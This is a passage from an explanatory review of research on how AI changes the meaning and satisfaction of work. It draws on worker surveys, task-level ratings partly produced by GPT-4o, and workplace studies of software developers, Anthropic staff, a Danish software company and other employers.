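About 8% of Finns feared being replaced in 2018, and the share was the same in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because Statistics Finland switched from in-person interviews to an online form between the two surveys, and people may admit to worries more readily on a form. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The American question is about a possibility and the Finnish one about the near future, so the levels aren't comparable, but the American increase is large for a single year.

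Many people who are not personally at risk expect AI to make work worse. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), American adults said they feared that AI would make work less meaningful. The survey measures expectations about society, and people often overestimate how much a change will affect them when they imagine how it will feel.

SmarterArticles cites a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India that gives a rough idea of how many workers could suffer the loss Gans describes. One third of workers were intrinsically motivated by their jobs, and one in five said they would not leave even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. People might answer differently if they were actually offered the money, but the survey suggests that a large minority would lose something that a raise could not easily replace.

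Gans's model implies that worried workers are more likely to leave. Bryson and colleagues linked the 2018 Finnish survey to official employment records, which allows a partial check. Over the next five years, people who had feared replacement were no more likely than others to change occupation or return to education. They were also no more likely to lose their jobs, except in 2020, during the pandemic. Their fears were about the robots and software of 2018, so the same test would be more informative for people who became worried after seeing a chatbot do part of their job.

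## Surveys of which tasks workers want to keep

Theories that AI improves work assume that it takes over the dull tasks, and theories that it makes work worse assume that it takes over the satisfying ones. Surveys about whole jobs can't show which has happened because they combine all of a person's tasks. Some researchers therefore ask people about one task at a time and compare the answers with what AI can do.

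That comparison is easier if we separate exposure, adoption and wishes. A task is exposed if AI could do it or make it much faster. Adoption means that people use AI for the task. Wishes are whether the people who do the task want AI to take it over. This invented example shows how our manager's tasks could differ on all three.

| Task | Exposure: could AI do it? | Adoption: does she use AI for it? | Wishes: does she want AI to do it? |
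|---|---|---|---|
| Putting reviews into the company template | Yes | No, the company's software doesn't allow it | Yes |
| Deciding what a review should say | Largely | Yes, when she is short of time | No |
| Telling someone in person that they won't be promoted | No | No | No |

A forecast based only on exposure to AI would treat filling in a template and making a judgement alike, even if AI would relieve a worker of a chore by doing the first and take away a part of the job she cares about by doing the second.

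### Rating tasks for freedom and happiness

Most researchers in this area start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 923 occupations into about 18,800 short task descriptions. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, recruited 202 American workers online to rate 171 of these tasks from 22 occupations. They kept only tasks that at least three workers said they knew very well.

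Workers said how far they agreed with 33 statements about each task, on a five-point scale. The statements covered five subjects:

- Pointlessness: whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing the task.
- Value: whether the task matters to the team, and whether it offers freedom, feedback and a sense of accomplishment. Several of these statements come from the job characteristics model.
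- Status: whether dropping the task would make the worker look less competent or important.
- Human abilities: whether the task needs empathy, personal contact, moral judgement, new ideas or leadership.
- Flourishing: whether the task makes the worker happy and supports their health, relationships and sense of purpose.

Workers also rated 12 traits they might want in an AI assistant, and 197 developers rated the traits they would build into one. The largest difference was that workers preferred a straightforward AI, while developers preferred a polite one.

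To cover the rest of the economy, the researchers used the language model GPT-4o in place of workers. They gave it a job title and a task, told it to answer as someone in that job, and asked for a short reason before each rating. This produced ratings for 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations.

The study counted a task as exposed to AI if it ranked in the top quarter of an index that matches patents for AI inventions to task descriptions. It compared 3,179 exposed computer-based tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, adjusting for sector and occupation. On seven of the 33 statements, the two groups differed by at least 0.1 points, a statistically significant gap.

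| Statement about the task | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed ones (points) |
|---|---|
| Requires new ideas | +0.29 |
| Makes me feel happy and positive | +0.13 |
| I am free to decide how to do it | +0.11 |
| Makes me feel socially supported | −0.11 |
| Builds relationships | −0.15 |
| Requires awareness of other people's emotions | −0.21 |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |

Ranjit and colleagues conclude that AI may disproportionately reach the tasks that give workers a sense of agency or happiness. The gaps for happiness and freedom are each about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. The seven statements do not include "This task feels meaningful and worthwhile" or any of the statements about pointlessness. Exposed tasks may therefore be slightly more enjoyable than others without being clearly more meaningful.

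A task can also be exposed to AI without the worker losing it. An art director's rough layouts count as exposed whether AI replaces her sketches or gives her ten more to choose from. The experiments on dividing the work suggest she would feel quite differently about the two.

### How far to trust the language model's ratings

The researchers checked GPT-4o against the workers in several ways, first by measuring agreement between raters with a coefficient that equals 1 when they agree perfectly. Workers who rated the same task reached 0.63, and adding GPT-4o as an extra rater raised this to 0.74.

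Some of that improvement comes from adding any steady rater. When the researchers shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks, adding them still raised the coefficient by 0.079, compared with 0.108 for the real ratings. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on judging the tasks correctly. The rest was more than chance would produce, so GPT-4o's ratings did contain some real information about the tasks.

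GPT-4o's ratings differed from workers' ratings by about 1.1 points on average, while workers in the same job differed from one another by about 1.0. So GPT-4o predicts a worker's rating almost as well as another worker's rating does, but neither is very accurate. Both differences are several times larger than the gaps in the table.

That wouldn't matter if GPT-4o's errors were random, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of tasks. Systematic errors don't. Suppose GPT-4o rates creative-sounding tasks as 0.2 points happier than workers would, because people tend to write about creative work in glowing terms. If such tasks make up 70% of the exposed group and 10% of the other, this error alone produces a gap of 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.12 points. That is about the size of the reported gap in happiness, and it would appear even if workers enjoyed both groups of tasks equally.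 (These numbers are invented.)

Ranjit and colleagues report that GPT-4o's ratings were more uniform and more optimistic than the workers'. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o rated running orientations for new employees 3.50 for flourishing, while human resources specialists rated it 1.69. GPT-4o rated drafting legal documents 0 for pointlessness, while lawyers rated it 1.93.

In their most useful check, the researchers left out GPT-4o's ratings and used only the workers' ratings of the 171 tasks. They found the same pattern for six of the seven statements, including happiness and freedom. The exception was the need for new ideas, which had shown the largest gap. The researchers suggest that workers underestimated how novel their tasks were, but it is at least as likely that GPT-4o overestimated it, since only the workers actually do these tasks.

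People's answers therefore give some support to the finding about happiness and freedom, but little to the one about creativity. They are also a limited check, because the researchers favoured exposed tasks when choosing what to ask about, leaving fewer unexposed tasks for comparison.

Estimates of exposure are uncertain too. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review that found different measures of exposure often lead to contradictory conclusions. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) objects to scores that rest on a language model's judgement without outside evidence. Measures based on patents avoid that problem, but patents describe inventions, which may differ from what an AI agent can do in an office in late 2026.

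### Tasks that feel pointless

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, June 2026) used the same 202 workers' ratings to measure the meaning of individual tasks. The researchers adapted the five statements about pointlessness from David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers could combine all five into a single score. The score measures the absence of meaning in a task rather than its presence.

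One nurse in the data rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, but rated recording patients' information and vital signs as less meaningful. Her answers are consistent with the trials of AI scribes, in which doctors became less exhausted.

Workers were more willing to automate tasks they found pointless. For each standard deviation increase in how pointless they found a task, their desire to automate it rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and the human involvement they thought it needed fell by 0.22 points.

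The link between how pointless a task felt and how much workers wanted AI to do it is probably real. Each worker gave both ratings, so answering habits could have created a false link, as in the questionnaires about AI and engagement. But someone who ticks high numbers out of habit would also have rated the need for human involvement higher, and that rating was lower for tasks that felt more pointless. It is unclear from the data how much of the link reflects tasks that everybody finds dull and how much reflects individual taste.

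Workers can find a task pointless even when other people need it. For example, they gave high pointlessness scores to processing loan applications and preparing legal documents. Ghia and colleagues suggest that automating such tasks could preserve their function while giving people more time for work they value. That would be an achievement swap of the kind Scripter describes.

### What workers want to hand over

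*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of what workers want, collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers first described their job in a short recorded interview and considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task if the AI could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

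The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. When people gave a rating of at least 3, their most common reason, in 69% of cases, was that automation would free time for more valuable work. They cited repetitiveness in 47% of cases and stress in 26%.

Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28, so enjoyment accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in how much they wanted tasks automated. Shao and colleagues asked workers to think about enjoyment just before they gave the rating, which may have strengthened the link. Workers evidently want to keep some tasks they don't enjoy and would give away some they do. They may want to keep a dull task because it protects their job or standing, and Ranjit and colleagues included statements about status in their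 survey to detect such motives.

Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above the midpoint. One worker wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation". This is consistent with the finding that students felt less pride in stories that an AI had planned.

Across all occupations, 28% of workers expressed fear or another negative feeling about AI in the interview. Among them, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared replacement, and 16% (under 5% of all participants) said it lacked human qualities. People who refused AI because it made mistakes in early 2025 may accept a better system, while those who feared replacement may like a better system even less.

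Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much control they wanted to keep, using a five-step Human Agency Scale. At the lowest step, the AI handles the task alone. At the middle step, the person and the AI are equal partners, and at the highest, the AI can't work without continuous human involvement. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group that mostly chose the highest step. Workers wanted more human involvement than a panel of AI experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the remaining quarter.

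However, the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who distrusted the AI might answer that a great deal was needed, even if she wished she could leave the task to it. Her answer would reflect her view of the technology as much as her wish for control. The experts' answers are also from early 2025, and agents can now finish many tasks that then needed a person.

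Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Each person rated nine scenarios from different parts of life in which an AI agent could do the whole task. People were less willing to delegate work and health tasks than travel or communication tasks. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling if AI did a task wanted to delegate less of it, even after the researchers adjusted for trust in the agent, expected savings and other factors.

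People who were open to some automation also described how they wanted the agent to work. About two thirds asked for help or collaboration, and 48% asked it to do the task itself (some asked for both). Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy", meaning that the agent does much of the work while people stay involved or keep the final say. Yet only 8.8% explicitly asked to review or approve the result. Some of the others may have taken that for granted or not thought about it.

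Workers in these surveys rated tasks one at a time and did not rate the job that would remain if they gave some of them up. Someone might happily give up each of ten easy tasks and then find that the remaining work left her no chance to rest, as the customer service staff in Waardenburg's study did.

### From exposure to adoption

Exposure predicts adoption well across countries. In *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), exposure alone accounts for 61% to 81% of the differences between countries in AI use, depending on which of three companies supplied the usage data. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 across 101 countries between how much work people could delegate to agents and how much they use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. But Claude's developer also made the models that rated the work, and the usage figures count conversations rather than delegated tasks. Rich countries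 also have more office jobs and better internet access, which would raise both exposure and use.

Within occupations, AI use is less closely linked to what AI can do. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, cite Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that people use AI for far fewer of an occupation's activities than estimates of AI's capability would suggest. Workers may not use AI for a suitable task because they lack access, connecting the software costs too much, or there is little demand. Adopting AI also doesn't always change which tasks people do, since the office workers with Copilot kept the same mix.

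Lee and colleagues collected about 888,000 files of instructions for AI agents from the software-sharing site GitHub, as stronger evidence of adoption than conversations with AI. Someone who writes instructions for an agent to repeat a job has probably decided to hand it over, whereas a single prompt may be an experiment. The researchers measured how closely the files' descriptions matched nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks.

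Higher wages went with a closer match in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but with a weaker match in those that require a master's degree or more. This may be because highly paid experts are holding on to work they value or because their work is too hard to specify in advance, but Lee and colleagues can't tell which. Their files also show what people on GitHub have built, but not who uses it. For example, the files could include a programmer's instructions for writing performance reviews that no manager has ever opened.

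Workers' use of AI seems to be only weakly related to their wish for automation. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for just 1.26% of Claude use in December 2024 and January 2025. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those occupations, but it suggests that early users were not mainly the people who most wanted relief. The experts' ratings of what AI could do were also only weakly correlated with what workers wanted (0.17). Employers who automate whatever is technically possible will therefore often take tasks that people want to keep, and in Gans's model some employers have a reason to take those tasks.

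### What workers stand to lose

What is at stake depends on how many people value their work for more than the pay. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, used the representative survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four countries that came up earlier in connection with Gans's model. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He sorted workers by their main motive:

- 33% were driven mainly by the work itself, including its purpose and what they learned from it.
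- 26% were driven mainly by pay and benefits.
- 23% valued the company of other people most.
- 17% valued status and recognition most.

Jacobs also asked how much guaranteed income people would need to leave their job. Most would leave for their current salary, but one in five would refuse even 120% of it. That share was similar among people on low (21%), middle (18%) and high incomes (22%), and among white-collar (21%) and blue-collar workers (17%), which suggests that attachment to work is not limited to people with good jobs.

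The groups differ less than their labels suggest. The median worker driven by the work itself would leave for 80% of salary, and the median worker driven by pay would leave for 70%, or $40,000 against $35,000 on a $50,000 salary. These medians can exaggerate the gap because people answered in steps of ten percentage points. After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, Jacobs found an average gap of about two points, or $1,000 a year on the same salary. The gap rises to five or six points when he accounts for people who refused every offer.

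Both medians are below full pay, so even most people who value the work itself would accept less than full pay to stop. The loss from automation is likely to fall unevenly, because many people might be glad to leave.

If the pattern in the survey by Ranjit and colleagues is right, the threat from AI also depends on what people value in their work. People who work mainly for the company of others could keep the tasks that matter most to them for longer than people who enjoy the freedom to solve a problem in their own way, because tasks that build relationships are less exposed.

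Jacobs asked about giving up a whole job, but AI usually takes over one task at a time. A worker who would never resign for 120% of her salary might still let an AI agent do the task she likes best, because each handover seems small. Researchers could measure that loss by asking how much extra pay people would need to give up their favourite task and keep the rest.

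## Interviews and observation inside workplaces

A survey can show that people enjoy their work less than they did a year ago, but seldom why. Researchers who spend months in a workplace, or interview people for an hour at a time, can learn which tasks people took on, who expected it of them and when the excitement wore off. They can also hear one person describe both a gain and a loss, which would cancel out in an average score.

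Researchers who interview or observe workers study one company or a few dozen people, usually volunteers, so they can't say how common an experience is. They also rarely have a comparison group, so they can't tell whether AI caused the changes they see.

### Taking on more work by choice

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. The company gave its staff broad access to AI tools but did not require their use. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the university, that she regularly worked on site, sat in on meetings and watched how people organized their days. She also conducted more than 40 interviews. According to *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the interviewees worked in engineering, product, design, research and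 operations.

People's jobs widened as they took on tasks that a colleague would have done before or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which shortened their breaks. They also did more at once, and some ran several AI agents in the background while they reviewed code or attended meetings.

While prompting and experimenting, people talked about momentum and being able to do more. Looking back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. One worker who had expected to save time and work less said, "But then really, you don't work less."

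Suppose, using invented numbers, that our manager needs an hour to write a review alone and 20 minutes with a chatbot. Her eight yearly reviews now take 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 8 hours. She is pleased, so she offers her team quarterly reviews, which brings the total to 10 hours 40 minutes. She could truthfully say after any one review that AI had made it easier, and at the end of the year that reviews had taken a third more of her time. If other managers copy her, she can't return to yearly reviews without seeming to neglect her team.

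Ye describes a similar cycle: people who can do more produce more, expectations rise to match, and what used to be extra effort becomes the standard. Workers also felt pressure when they saw how much their colleagues were doing. Nobody ordered the extra work, but it may not have stayed voluntary. In the terms of self-determination theory, people may have started it for autonomous reasons and continued for controlled ones.

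The Berkeley researchers had no similar company without AI for comparison, and a young technology company might have become busier anyway. Other evidence on working hours is mixed. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, concluded that AI lengthens the working day, especially where it makes workers much more productive or easier to monitor, and where they have little bargaining power. But in a randomized trial by Dillon and colleagues, people with Copilot worked less outside regular hours, and Germans in occupations more exposed to AI worked slightly shorter hours.

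These results could all be correct. Copilot mostly saved time on email, and workers can stop once they have answered it all. A software company always has another feature to build, so its staff can easily fill the time they save.

### From writing code to supervising it

Software developers have gone further than most workers in handing tasks to AI agents. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study by Vella and Blincoe that followed professional developers over time, in which 82% said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe use the term "supervisory engineering work" for the steering, evaluating and correcting of AI output that is replacing it.

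Before that shift, AI mostly helped developers with code they were still writing themselves. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, July 2026) reports on a four-day study of 22 developers at the software company SAP. The main tool was GitHub Copilot, and in the test sessions most participants relied more on its suggestions as they typed than on its chat window.

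Before the sessions began, all 22 developers agreed that AI helped with monotonous tasks. Sixteen were satisfied or very satisfied with the tools, and none were dissatisfied. But 10 disagreed with the statement "AI makes me feel more fulfilled in my work".

Nearly half of the 22 developers disagreed that AI makes them more fulfilled, but those who disagreed may feel less fulfilled or the same. With so few people, the true share among similar developers could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. The answers fit Afshar and colleagues' trial of AI scribes, in which relieving doctors of a chore did little for their fulfilment.

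### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. It surveyed 132 of them, interviewed 53, and analysed 200,000 session records from its coding agent, Claude Code. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, so most were still working closely with the agent.

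Anthropic's staff also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, this extra work made up about 16% of the total. It included small repairs, extra tests and convenient tools that nobody had had time to build. The Berkeley researchers saw the same kind of expansion, but Anthropic's staff mostly described it as a benefit.

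Engineers disagreed about whether the work was still enjoyable. One had expected to feel scared or bored but was excited to get more done, and said, "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code." Another said, "Spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling." A third, who had programmed for 25 years, said feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Anthropic suggests that people's reactions depend on which part of the job they found meaningful. This would explain why theories that predict gains and theories that predict losses can both be right within one team.

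Staff said that, on average, 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. They may have been indifferent to some of the other 56%, but people don't seem to hand over only their chores, even when they can choose.

Engineers who specialized in one part of the software could use Claude to work on other parts, which one said they had previously been "scared to touch". But they got less practice, and some worried that they no longer learned how a system worked by struggling to fix it. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which checking Claude's code requires the skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. Some engineers practised without Claude to stay sharp. Others thought they could relearn the skills if necessary, or that they would never need them.

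Some colleagues also relied on each other less. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but acknowledged that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed said their teamwork hadn't changed.

Anthropic sells Claude, and its employees did not answer anonymously, so they may have exaggerated the benefits. People with strong opinions were also more likely to respond, and the researchers interviewed the first 53 who responded. The accounts of loss are more credible because they go against the company's commercial interest. However, Anthropic presents itself as a "laboratory for responsible workplace transition", and publishing its employees' worries fits that image.

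The engineers' work was changing while Anthropic studied it. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 per session on average, and the number of times a person stepped in fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The engineers were describing an earlier stage of delegation than the current one.

### A year of AI at a Danish software company

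Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, studied a later stage of AI adoption at a more typical company, which has about 1,200 employees and builds software for public health, government and tax authorities. The company began introducing AI in January 2025, and a year later the researchers interviewed 21 people there, half of whom had worked in the industry for at least 20 years. Some used AI for drafting, and others had agents carry out tasks with many steps.

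The table shows how many people in each role mentioned each kind of difficulty at least once.

| Difficulty | Software engineers (10) | Testers (3) | Architects (3) | Senior managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of identity as a skilled maker | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Less meaning and satisfaction | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anxiety about answering for the AI's work | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| More mental effort | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
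| Distress about an uncertain future | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

One engineer had been proud of coding well and now felt that the skills he had worked hard on mattered less. Another said he had gone from being a software engineer who wrote code to one who "prompts an AI and then reads the code". The testers felt this loss less because their job had always been to judge other people's work. One tester enjoyed using AI to find gaps in her tests.

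Architects, who plan how the parts of a system fit together, could now build prototypes without waiting for a programmer, a gain the engineers did not share. One was delighted: "I suddenly had a developer in my back pocket." But he also said AI was taking away the fun of working in the code and had made him "just a prompt monkey".

Alami and colleagues infer that the losses depend less on how much people use AI than on whether it takes over the work that uses their expertise. This fits the experiments in which people felt less ownership when AI did the central part of a task. It could also explain why surveys find so little difference between users and non-users, since a tester and an engineer may use AI equally often but be affected differently.

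The 10 out of 10 result doesn't show that AI harms every engineer, because the researchers set out to study psychological costs and asked about concerns and about being responsible for code that the interviewee hadn't written. If they had asked equally pointed questions about benefits, all 10 might have named some. The questions are less likely to explain the differences between roles, because the researchers used one interview guide for everybody, but the sample included only three testers and three architects.

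Some of the distress came from how the company introduced AI. The company defined five "maturity levels", from novice to full use of agents, and wanted staff to reach the upper ones. Employees rated themselves against these levels while reading news about layoffs. A test manager called the measuring "offensive and uncomfortable" and thought fear was motivating people to use AI. The company also had not finished its rules on what employees could use AI for, and a project manager had heard colleagues say they did nothing because they didn't know what was allowed.

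The company had an AI director, an AI "ambassador" on each project and constant internal messages about AI. Its employees might well have told Gallup that their employer had a clear AI strategy, the answer that was associated with higher engagement in Gallup's panel. But they had neither clear permission nor assurance that a low rating wouldn't cost them their jobs.

Engineers tried to protect what they valued. One began each day by coding by hand. Several checked the AI's output line by line because they were accountable for it, though one said this meant working harder than before.

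### More enjoyment and less satisfaction

The architect's mixed feelings seem to be common among people who use agents. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They used a questionnaire rather than interviews, but asked in unusual detail what supervising an agent is like.

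| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents reduced their workload | 83% |
| Agents made coding more enjoyable | 72% |
| At least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding | 63% |
| They sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long | 50% |
| Agents made coding more enjoyable and also reduced their satisfaction with the work | 25% |

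The last row means that about a third of the people who enjoyed coding more were also less satisfied with their work. Developers most often found it demanding to understand code they hadn't written, track changes across files and sessions, and work without knowing whether the result was correct.

Wu and colleagues relate this to the job demands-resources model, in which a job's demands mainly cause strain and its resources, such as helpful tools, mainly produce engagement. A new tool can add to both demands and resources. In their data, developers who found supervision more demanding tended to be less satisfied and to doubt themselves more, but they did not generally enjoy coding less. For example, those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work tended to report a greater loss of satisfaction from using agents (a correlation of 0.34).

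A worker can therefore enjoy watching a feature appear in ten minutes and still end the week dissatisfied because she spent it checking work that doesn't feel like hers. The passive users in the experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues showed a similar split between enjoyment and dissatisfaction within half an hour. The Berkeley interviews suggest that the timing also differs, with workers feeling enjoyment in the moment and strain over the course of a month.

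Workers who feel more capable with AI can also be mistaken. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* cites a randomized trial in which developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, yet believed afterwards they had been 20% faster. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. But people who misjudge their speed by that much could also misjudge how much strain a tool saves them.

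The survey by Wu and colleagues probably makes agents look somewhat better than they are for developers as a whole, because it left out anyone who had tried them and given up. The researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, some of which may have come from bots, mostly because people had answered too quickly to be credible. They surveyed everyone only once, so dissatisfaction may be making supervision feel harder, rather than the other way around.

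Some developers may leave the profession. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a November study of programming with and without AI, predicts disenchantment among developers who depend on being absorbed in their work, enjoy learning new programming languages or like discussing code with others. It also suggests that the profession may begin to attract a different kind of person. If so, satisfaction in later surveys could rise just because different people are answering them.

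### Supervising AI in hospitals, shops and factories

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers industries beyond software. Between 2023 and 2025, Armstrong and Shah's group at MIT interviewed AI leaders, managers and some workers at more than 20 large companies, and met with representatives of more than 50. Across industries, they saw workers move from doing a task to supervising it. At some companies, customer service staff now oversee a customer's conversation with a bot instead of talking to the customer themselves.

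Workers began moving from doing tasks to supervising machines well before generative AI. Pilots have supervised autopilots since the 1950s, and machinists went from cutting metal by hand to watching a computer-controlled machine cut it. The resulting jobs vary widely. Nuclear power plant operators have intense but interesting and well-paid work, while people who watch over factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range with AI. Interpreting results and finding out what went wrong takes skill and attention, but workers who only read through generated text may find it tedious.

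The employers most likely to improve jobs used AI for work that both they and their staff wanted to get rid of. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals, AI drafted visit notes and replies to patients' messages, which doctors and nurses had been writing at home in what they called "pajama time". Another hospital system used AI to summarize patients' notes for nurses at the end of a shift, because long handovers were keeping them from getting home on time. A mechanical engineer who had tried to learn programming from rude strangers on internet forums got patient answers from a chatbot.

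Other companies met resistance when they used AI for tasks that workers enjoyed and took pride in. This is consistent with surveys in which many workers want to keep such tasks. Employers therefore sometimes learn which tasks their staff value only after they have started giving them to AI.

The way workers use an AI tool can reveal things their managers hadn't asked about. One retailer gave shop staff a chatbot to look up products and stock. Some staff also asked it personal questions, which revealed insecurities about the job and tensions in their teams. Managers could learn from these questions, but staff might stop asking them if they knew their managers were reading them.

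The MIT study is better evidence of what companies wanted than of how workers felt. Many of the people interviewed were managers, and much of the report describes how a tool was meant to be used rather than its effect. A manager who says that AI has freed nurses from paperwork may be right, but nurses are in a better position to know. Google, which sells AI, paid for part of the research.

Both groups of researchers offer advice they have not tested. Ye suggests that teams pause before major decisions, handle AI output in batches instead of reacting to each result, and set aside time to talk to each other. Armstrong and Shah advise employers to preserve teamwork even where one person with AI could do a team's work, because people also learn from colleagues and come to trust them. They also suggest planting random errors in AI output and rewarding workers who catch them.

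Planted errors might keep a supervisor alert and give her some evidence that her judgement matters. They might also feel like a trap, especially to people as anxious about accountability as the Danish engineers. Their effect would probably depend on whether a missed error led to training or to a bad performance review.
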